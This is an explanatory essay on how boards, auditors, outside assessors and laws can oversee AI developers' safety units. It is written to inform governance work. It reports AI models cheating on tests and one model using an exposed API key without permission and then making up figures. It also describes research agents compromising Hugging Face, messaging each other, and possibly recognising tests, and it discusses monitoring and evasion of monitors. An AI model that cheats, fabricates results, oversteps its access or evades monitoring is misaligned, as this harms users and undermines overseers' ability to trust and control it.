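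Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests the models themselves. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* reports that on Gray Swan's measure of cheating to get a better grade, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each did so 4.1% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. Gemini's rate is clearly far higher than the others. The gap between 0.8% and 4.1% is much less certain, because the test used only 25 scenarios. Repeating each scenario many times makes the rates precise for those 25, but they remain much less precise as estimates of how the models behave in other situations.

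Even a perfect test of a model would not show how good the developer's safety unit is, because the model's behaviour also depends on the people who trained it, and a good unit may work at a company whose models are unusually hard to control. To judge the unit, outsiders would need to know what it advised and whether the company followed that advice.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to argue publicly about which number should trigger a limit on AI development. The argument matters to safety units because their duties usually depend on capability thresholds, and thresholds based on ordinary benchmarks become less useful as models improve. In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure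 AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR couldn't tell how much longer a task it could complete. A company with a 20-hour threshold could not have determined from this estimate whether the model had crossed it.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is

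L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. OpenAI measures loss after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitoring models' written reasoning.

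Perplexity is attractive because a model can't run out of text to predict as it can run out of exam questions, and because nobody has to guess which dangerous ability will appear next. Pachocki acknowledged that companies use different data, that the measure doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that it misses improvements made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, so small gains near that floor could bring large jumps in ability.

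Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. His best evidence came from OpenAI's models, which he compared using Anthropic's version of a general capability index. IT之家 gives the numbers:

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
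|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but reinforcement learning made o3 far more capable than GPT-4o. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

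Kaplan also thinks the measure would be easy to game. A company could change its training at almost no cost so that the loss looked worse but the model was no weaker, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports. Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher who did his analysis at the group Aether, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable.

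Kaplan also objects that if companies agreed to limit only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Limiting the measured activity could therefore increase the more dangerous, unmeasured one, as Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict.

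In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used 19 models with public weights to estimate how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. At a fixed perplexity, the models gained 6.9 points a year on a capability index, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. That is 52% as fast, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%, so a limit might halve the speed of progress at most. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would apply neatly to the leading companies, which would work much harder on other methods if a limit closed off pretraining. He adds that halving the speed might still be worthwhile.

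Kaplan argues convincingly against relying on loss alone, though Pachocki wrote of limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would add an index of a model's ability after all training, direct tests of whether it can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies. If a company games one of several measures, the gaming is likely to show up on another. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz criticises perplexity on similar grounds but still considers it highly useful, and quotes a METR employee who prefers it to counting computing power.

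A computing-power threshold that seemed cautious when legislators chose it can end up too high to cover the models they had in mind, because better methods let companies build more capable models with less computing power. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model using a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, and many with far fewer.

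### What a board can still use

A board that gave up on indicators would have to rely on impressions, which a confident executive can manipulate more easily than a number. An imprecise measure can still be good enough for some purposes. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, then revised this to 4.7 months in February, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. The institute warned against reading any single benchmark as a precise measure, but the direction was the same across models and methods. On either estimate, a board would have needed to review its safeguards within the year.

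Indicators are most useful for detecting a decline. Suppose a model fails 3% of 1,000 independent scenarios, and the unit repeats the test after every update. Chance alone will move the result by about half a point. The board could require an investigation whenever the measured failure rate exceeds 4.6%, three standard errors above the usual level, which would produce a false alarm about once in several hundred tests. If an update doubled the true failure rate to 6%, the unit would have about a 96% chance of catching it on the first test. If the true rate rose only to 4%, the chance would be about 15%, so a result below the limit wouldn't prove that nothing has changed.

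An alarm should lead to an inquiry rather than a penalty. If the head of the unit expects to lose money when the figure reaches 4.6%, they will be strongly tempted to drop a few awkward scenarios. The inquiry should also cover suspiciously good results, because an abrupt improvement might mean either that the safeguards are working or that the model has learned to recognise the test, as some people suspect with Anthropic's newer models.

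Test scores can be a reasonable basis for choosing between two models when both take the same test under the same conditions and the gap is large. In OpenAI's study of warnings, the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real work, even though the test understated how well they all behaved. Companies' own comparisons need more care. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz complains that Google compared its new model with one older model on some measures and a different one on others, so that the new model always won.

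Ranking safety units by the number of weaknesses they report is hard to defend. If one unit reports 40 serious weaknesses in a year and another reports four, the first may be better at finding them or may work with worse models. A regulator that used such a ranking would also encourage units to hide weaknesses if it rewarded low counts, or to split them into smaller ones if it rewarded high counts.

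The worst use of benchmark figures is to set pay. BP paid bonuses for a low injury rate, and English hospital managers could lose their jobs over waiting times. Both groups had good figures while people were in danger. A safety unit's figures are even noisier, so a bonus would mostly reward luck. It would also give staff a reason to choose easier tests, when the company relies on them to choose hard ones.

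One way to measure a unit's judgement more directly is to give it a problem whose answer somebody already knows. Anthropic researchers tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth failed, having been able to question the model but not examine its inner workings or training data.

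A board could commission a similar exercise from outsiders once or twice a year, without telling the unit which model contains the flaw. The sample would still be small, so a unit that found 17 of 20 planted flaws could have a true success rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%. Planted flaws are also limited to ones that somebody has already thought of. But the unit would at least learn which flaws it had missed, and the board could ask whether better access would have helped.

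## Reporting to the board, the regulator and the public, and checking the reports

An exercise with planted flaws tests a safety unit's judgement once or twice a year. The rest of the time, directors rely on what the unit and the company's executives tell them. Regulators and the public know even less, and all three groups need a way to check what they are told.

### Three audiences

Directors need to know which decisions the company made, when an executive overrode the unit, who disagreed, and what nearly went wrong. They can question people about these things, but with a page of test scores they mostly have to trust whoever wrote it. Quarterly reports are frequent enough for most of this, but directors need to hear about serious incidents sooner.

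A regulator needs evidence it can test, so access to a company's monitoring records is more useful to it than a longer report. If the company reports that it monitors 99.9% of its agents' sessions, the regulator should be able to pick some sessions itself and check whether they appear in those records.

The public needs enough information to compare a company's promises with its conduct. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced rules for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes the first six incidents OpenAI published. In one, a model answering a routine question about earnings in a Californian county found an exposed API key (a credential that gives software access to a service) and used it without permission. It still failed to get the figures, so it made some up.

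OpenAI now intends to disclose such incidents quickly, even before it has fully fixed the cause, instead of letting them accumulate. That is a clear improvement, because the public heard about the incident with the key nearly four months after OpenAI discovered it on 25 May.

Rival companies read public reports too. OpenAI wrote in November that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. If every developer published its yearly number of overrides, exceptions and pauses, each would have less reason to assume that the others were following weaker standards.

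### A one-page report for directors

The following report is for the invented developer whose scorecard appeared earlier. The head of the safety unit writes it and sends it to the board committee ten days after the quarter ends. The chief executive receives it at the same time and does not clear it beforehand.

| Line | Entry for the quarter |
|---|---|
| Decisions | 20 recommendations: 14 to proceed, 4 to proceed with conditions, 2 to delay. A list gives the date of each decision and the name of the person who made it |
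| Overrides | 1. The chief executive released a coding model that the unit wanted to hold for two weeks. Written reasons attached |
| Dissent | 2 members of the unit opposed an internal deployment that the unit approved. Their own notes attached |
| Exceptions and pauses | 3 exceptions in force, one of them renewed twice. 2 pauses, of 5 hours and 3 days |
| Near misses | 6 unauthorised actions by models. The slowest report took 9 days to reach the unit; the limit is 24 hours |
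| Work not done | The unit received 85% of its computing power and shortened 4 tests |
| Missed targets | The slowest stopping drill took 41 minutes; the limit is 30 |
| Decisions needed | Whether to renew the oldest exception, and whether to order an outside test in place of the shortened ones |

Dissenters write their own notes because a summary tends to soften their objections. The line on near misses includes the longest time taken to report one as well as the total, since a company can have few incidents and still be slow to report them.

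A summary can hide the scale of a problem from a board. At Wells Fargo, an American bank, staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. A presentation in May 2015 left directors believing that the bank had dismissed about 230 employees over this. The real number was about 5,300 over five years, and the directors learned it only when the bank settled with regulators in September 2016, according to the investigation that the independent directors published the following year.

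#### Testing it on the summer of 2026

This report, for the quarter from April to June, would have gone out to OpenAI's directors on 10 July, the day before the company's agents began to compromise Hugging Face. The directors would probably have met to discuss it after the attack had started.

The dates in this case were unlucky, but the delay is typical. On average, an incident on a random day happens about 45 days before the quarter ends, and writing the report takes another ten, for a total delay of about 55 days. The unit therefore needs to send urgent notices as well as quarterly reports. Under the specimen mandate, the unit would hear of any unauthorised action within 24 hours. If it then had three more days to tell the committee's chair that a model had reached the internet or taken over an internal system, the chair would have received notice of the events of 26 May by 30 May, six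 weeks before the attack.

Even that depends on somebody reporting the event. The team that saw agents exchanging messages in late May didn't tell the company's leaders, so the line for near misses might have been blank. A company can reduce this risk by filling its incident register automatically from security alerts and monitoring logs, and having staff explain the entries. The alert of 27 June would then have appeared in the register even though the staff on call saw no need to stop the evaluation. The chair would have heard by 1 July, before the evaluations resumed, and could have asked who was approving the restart.

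### The reports developers publish

| Report | When it appears | What it covers | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | At a model's release | The model being released | Outside testers, for the parts they worked on |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Every three to six months | All public models, and internal ones that Anthropic judges to pose significant extra risks | Outside reviewers, if the policy requires a review or the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one |
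| OpenAI's incident disclosures | As incidents arise | Unexpected or concerning behaviour | No regular outside reviewer |
| OpenAI's mission report | Yearly | Progress toward the company's charitable mission | The attorneys general of California and Delaware, against the 2025 agreements |

A system card usually gives more detail on a single model than the other reports do, but a company writes one only if it releases the model. The research models that attacked Hugging Face were not meant for release. A periodic report like Anthropic's suits such models better, because a danger can appear months before a launch or without one. To check which internal models the report leaves out, Anthropic's board could ask for a list of all the company's internal models, with a one-line reason for each omission.

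Outside review is also more valuable for a Risk Report than for a system card. An outside tester who examined one danger can vouch for a few pages of a card, while a reviewer of a Risk Report can question the whole argument for going ahead, including evidence that the company left out of the public version. The Trust's power to ask for a review is therefore useful, provided it doesn't wait until a report looks doubtful. If it does wait, the company will know that most of its reports will go unreviewed.

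#### The missing mission report

Under the 2025 agreements, OpenAI's commercial company must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026 that the first report was due soon, because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published it. A report on a full year may reasonably take a few months to write, so the delay alone doesn't prove a breach.

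The campaigners listed eight questions for the report to answer. Until it appears, other sources answer some of them in part.

| Question | What is public so far |
|---|---|
| What counts as a "safety and security" decision? | The committee's chair has given examples, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract |
| How has the committee used its authority? | It formally requested two delays; the models and reasons are unknown |
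| What resources does the committee have? | No figures for staff or money |
| How did the committee learn of incidents? | It oversees the review of the Hugging Face attack; what it knew beforehand is unknown |
| How do directors manage their two loyalties? | They must attend yearly training; OpenAI hasn't described any conflict or how it was settled |
| How would OpenAI stop competing and assist a safer project, as its Charter promises? | No published plan |
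| Would the nonprofit keep its powers after a sale of shares to the public? | No published confirmation |
| How does the company decide which directors are independent? | The board makes the judgement; its standard is not public |

Some of these questions are easy to answer. OpenAI could settle the question about scope by publishing the relevant clause of the contract. The question about independence has become more pressing because the two directors who joined in July run companies that OpenAI's website presents as customers. The *OpenAI Report Card* also describes a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes.

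The mission report may disappoint when it comes out. Ebrahim (2026), a scholar at Tufts University, notes that the board of a public benefit corporation decides what to put in its annual benefit report. OpenAI could likewise fill its mission report with scientific discoveries and charitable grants while saying little about the safety committee. The attorneys general can use the eight questions as a standard for judging the report.

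### Three lines of responsibility

Large companies often divide work on risk using what auditors call the three-lines model. The first line is the teams that run the business and manage its risks. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who oversee them. The third is the internal auditors, who check both groups and report to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, published the current version of the model in 2020.

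At an AI developer, the research and product teams take the risks. They train the models, set up the test environments and switch on the monitors. The safety unit oversees these teams by setting standards and judging whether the teams have met them. An internal auditor would check, among other things, whether the monitors were on and whether the safety unit had ever stopped anyone by withholding approval.

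The model's value depends on giving these jobs to different people. A researcher who designs a safeguard is poorly placed to judge whether it is sufficient, and a safety officer who made that judgement can't audit it. OpenAI made it harder to see who oversees its researchers when it merged its safety work into its research organisation.

Banks had three lines of defence before the financial crisis and still lost enormous sums. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the arrangement had given banks a false sense of security. Responsibilities had blurred between the lines, and the staff who earned the revenue had much more status than those who checked them. A developer could easily make the same mistake by appointing an auditor whom senior researchers feel free to ignore.

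#### An auditor on the staff

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the work an internal auditor might do into three levels.

| Level | What the auditor checks | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities are valid, and whether safeguards block harmful output | Fast | High |
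| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, incident response | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Decision rights, escalation, overrides, release approvals | Slowly | Low |

The ratings are judgements, since no developer has tried all three and published the results. They are plausible because a new way of tricking a model can make last month's test of its safeguards worthless, while the rules on who may approve a release change much less often.

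Developers already pay for much outside work on models, so an internal auditor would add most at the other two levels. The failures of summer 2026 also occurred at those levels. OpenAI had switched off monitoring for the hacking evaluations, and staff didn't pass on what they had seen. An auditor could have found the monitoring gap by asking for a list of evaluations and checking which ones had monitors.

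Escalation is nearly as easy to audit. Each quarter, the auditor could pick 20 security alerts at random and trace who heard about each one. Suppose one alert in ten should have gone to the safety unit but didn't. The chance of finding at least one such case is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88,

or 88%. The work might take one person a week.

#### Staffing, timing and cost

A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Its own staff create less risk of leaks but may be too close to their colleagues. Gomez and colleagues favor a combination, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists. This executive would report directly to the board and propose a yearly plan for its approval.

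Timing the audits is harder because models are replaced quickly. The researchers cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would be about three releases out of date by the time of the next audit. They suggest auditing different subjects at different frequencies. By their ratings, a company might audit governance once a year, monitoring and access every quarter, and a model's safeguards whenever they change substantially.

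Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that auditing models has drawbacks. It requires scarce specialists and can delay a release. Some internal models change so fast that auditing them may be infeasible. Each auditor who can read code, logs or test results is another person a spy could steal them from. Companies can limit this risk by granting access in tiers, setting time limits, or having auditors work in a closed room. Each precaution slows the auditors and makes them a little more dependent on the people they audit.

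These are good reasons to start with governance, where auditors need few secrets. They are weaker reasons for having no internal audit at all.

### Six days at OpenAI

An internal auditor works for the company, so boards and the public also need checks by outsiders. The most revealing attempt at an outside check so far came after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI let two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigate on site.

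The investigation was too limited to treat as a full audit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators had only two days at first and returned twice, for a total of six days. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

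*OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the reports that OpenAI and the investigators published in August. The investigators' report gave the public quotations from the models' reasoning, while OpenAI's contained almost none of it in the models' own words. A timeline shows which systems the agents entered, but their reasoning is better evidence of whether they recognised that they were breaking limits, although a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable account of why it acted.

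OpenAI's report also left out its employees' reasoning, which affects who should answer for the failure. Mowshowitz reads the report as showing that a team saw the message board on several occasions and decided not to intervene or tell anyone senior. In Not For Private Gain's milder account, staff noticed the messages but didn't grasp their significance. If staff didn't understand what they saw, the company needs better training and clearer triggers, but if they understood and kept quiet, it needs to find out what they were afraid of. A board can't choose between these remedies from a timeline, so it should ask for the messages that staff sent each other at the time.

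### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026 the heads of several developers promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Altman spoke of "employee-like access". Within days, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which had more than 100 signatories, called for assessors to control what they publish, disclose the terms of their access, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also said that no developer should own or govern the assessors or give them other significant business.

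GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. It recommended that assessors cover at least three subjects: how a developer monitors its internal agents, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and whether its models are aligned.

OpenAI's first agreements, announced on 16 November, are much narrower. The table draws on OpenAI's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, and on two of the assessors' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

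| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves in advance which employees they may talk to |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
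| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks, on a handful of models |

#### Access

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can read models' raw reasoning, many transcripts of earlier training and tests, and the documents behind safety cases. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so OpenAI at least risks public criticism when it refuses.

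No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message each other. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected to this in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She also thought that only two of the four assessors could talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. This rule would probably deter an employee with bad news about a manager from contacting Apollo.

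OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. OpenAI has secrets to protect, and a first attempt will be cautious. But the attack on Hugging Face depended largely on what staff had noticed and whom they had told, and assessors are unlikely to learn that from approved interviews alone.

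#### Disputes, conflicts and publication

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. The committee will receive the unredacted report. This may be the best feature of the agreement, because directors who otherwise hear mainly from management will get evidence that management didn't write, although they will still need staff to help them interpret it.

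The conflict-of-interest rules matter because an assessor may hope for more work from the developer. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and desks. OpenAI can reject individual Transluce staff over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest.

Goodfire's independence is doubtful. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour. Its work may be very useful to OpenAI's researchers, but a board shouldn't count it as an independent check.

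Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn nothing from this assessment about the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face. Transluce and Apollo can explain publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions, which would give readers a rough idea of how much is missing.

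The assessors can publish unfavourable findings and complain to the board, so Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, was too harsh in concluding that the assessments don't look independent at all. Mowshowitz makes a more useful criticism, that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Nobody from outside is doing this kind of governance audit, although Gomez and colleagues rate it the cheapest kind.

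### What happens after a bad report

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

A board that receives a bad report has several choices short of dismissing the chief executive. If the evidence is weak, it can order an outside test and delay the model's release until the results arrive. It can require a stronger safeguard, end an exception or withdraw an executive's right to grant new ones. If an executive has wrongly overridden the unit twice, the board can require its own consent for the next few releases. It can also cut executives' pay. Directors should agree in advance on the likely response to each kind of failure, because it is awkward to decide on a colleague's penalty after the failure has happened.

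At Wells Fargo, such consequences came late and were large. After the scandal became public, the board cancelled or took back more than $100 million in pay from two senior executives. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing, and it did not lift the limit until 2025. If the directors had known the true number of dismissals in 2015, they could have acted when much milder measures might have worked.

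After the Hugging Face attack, the consequences for OpenAI came mostly from outside the company. The *OpenAI Report Card* records that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. California sued OpenAI the following month. OpenAI itself responded meaningfully by slowing some training and rewriting its rules. It has not announced any consequences imposed on an executive by the board's committee.

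The dismissals that did become public were those of three OpenAI safety researchers who had worked closely on the METR investigation. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had shared information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since companies need to protect confidential information. But colleagues could easily conclude that helping an investigator is riskier than leaving an evaluation running.

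When a report leads to nothing, people also stop putting effort into the next one. An employee who has reported three strange incidents and never heard back will probably not spend an evening writing up a fourth. Directors may then take the thinner report they receive as a sign that things have improved.

### Punishing bad news

A serious objection to all this is that if bad reports lead to penalties, the people who write them will learn to make them look better. English hospitals did this under the star ratings, and a safety unit has many more ways to hide a problem.

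A little arithmetic shows what a board can do about it. Suppose a manager who reports a near miss loses P, for example in bonus. One who hides it loses H if somebody finds out, which happens with probability d. A manager who cares only about money will report when

P < d × H.

If the penalty for concealment, H, is $50,000 and the chance of discovery, d, is 10%, the manager reports only when the cost of reporting, P, is less than $5,000. The board can raise H, but even a severe penalty does little when discovery is unlikely. It can also raise d by having auditors trace alerts, or cut P to zero so that honest reporting costs the manager nothing.

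Aviation chose to lower P. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator pays for the scheme but doesn't run it, so people don't have to report their mistakes to the body that could punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

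Denmark's experience suggests how much people hold back without such protection. In 2001 it passed a law that let air traffic controllers report mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Reports to the Danish air traffic service rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, presumably because controllers became more willing to report and not because flying became more dangerous.

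In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units and expected better-run teams to make fewer. The units whose staff felt able to discuss mistakes had higher recorded error rates, probably because staff hid fewer errors. A board that saw only those rates would have rewarded the wrong teams. With only eight units, the finding is suggestive at best, but it agrees with the Danish numbers.

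An AI developer would need to adapt the idea. Removing a name does little to hide who filed a report when only four people work on an evaluation, so staff would depend more on the promise of no penalty than on anonymity. Reports would also need to go to someone outside the management line, such as the internal auditor or an outside body that passed on lessons to other developers.

OpenAI already has a related policy, the *Raising Concerns Policy*, which it published in January 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes it as protecting employees' right to raise issues, including about AI safety. The policy covers retaliation, confidentiality and reports to outsiders. Such a policy mainly helps someone who sees a colleague or the company doing wrong. The staff on call on 27 June would have needed a different protection, for telling the safety unit a few days later that they might have made the wrong decision.

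A company can protect the person who reports a mistake and still hold those above them accountable. If an engineer admits within 24 hours to leaving a monitor off, the company should thank the engineer and fix the procedure. But if an executive reads that report and lets the evaluation continue unmonitored, the board should ask why, and the answer may reasonably affect the executive's pay or job.

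## What the law requires of a developer's internal safety governance

A company can withdraw a promise not to punish staff for reporting mistakes, just as it can cut its safety unit's budget or powers. A state can make some of these arrangements compulsory. It can use the company's own safety unit in four ways: by requiring the company to have one, requiring the company to follow its published safety framework, requiring reports, or checking the unit's work. The first three take little effort from the state because the company does most of the work, but the state can only find out whether that work is good by checking it.

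By December 2026 four texts, in force or adopted, did some of this.

| Text | Must a safety unit exist? | Must the company follow its own framework? | Outside check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, but the company must describe its internal governance | Yes | None required | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | In effect, yes | Yes | Outside tests of models, with exceptions | Voluntary; the law behind it is in force |
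| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Yes | None required | Signed; applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Much as in California | Yes | Yearly independent audit | Signed; starts on 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties a year later |

### California

The main duties in SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the summary attached to the act, they must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to a list of subjects, including its "internal governance practices" and the risks from models it uses internally.

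The law doesn't specify which governance practices a developer must adopt. If a developer's chief executive makes every safety decision after a short talk with one adviser, the developer could probably comply by writing down that procedure and following it.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

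The definition of an incident is narrow, though. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fell into another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That category excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the attack qualified. According to the California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of those cases probably fell outside the definition.

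The whistleblower rules are more useful to a safety unit. They protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which roughly describes the unit's staff. A large developer must give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously within the company, update them monthly on its response, and tell its officers and directors about the reports every quarter. An engineer on another team who notices something odd may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

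Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the framework and reporting rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

### The European code

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is much more detailed about who inside a company should do what. Its safety chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, into four roles.

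| Role | What the holder does | Who might hold it, in the Code's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervises how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk committee |
| Ownership | Manages the risks and responds to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Assesses risks, helps the owners and watches how they do | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who runs neither research nor products |
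| Assurance | Tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

This is close to the auditors' three-lines model with a board above it. A company that follows these examples can presume that it has met this part of the Code. Otherwise, it must show that its own arrangement is suitable. OpenAI, whose safety staff are now part of its research organisation, would therefore need to show either that an executive outside research does the monitoring or that its arrangement works as well.

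The Code also requires companies to give the people in these roles appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. It doesn't specify amounts, so a company could dispute what "appropriate" means. The requirement is still a stronger guarantee than the blog post that OpenAI's Superalignment team had to rely on.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's limit for a single violation.

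Europe's incident rules are also broader. Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, even if nobody was hurt. But the AI Act applies to models that a company puts on the EU market, so it might not cover research models like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed the final version, which largely follows California's law. It will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

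New York's most useful addition is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so New York may be able to clarify a vague duty without passing another law. Developers must also disclose their ownership and report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

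The amendments to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The bill the legislature first passed also required outside audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says negotiators quietly dropped that requirement after heavy lobbying.

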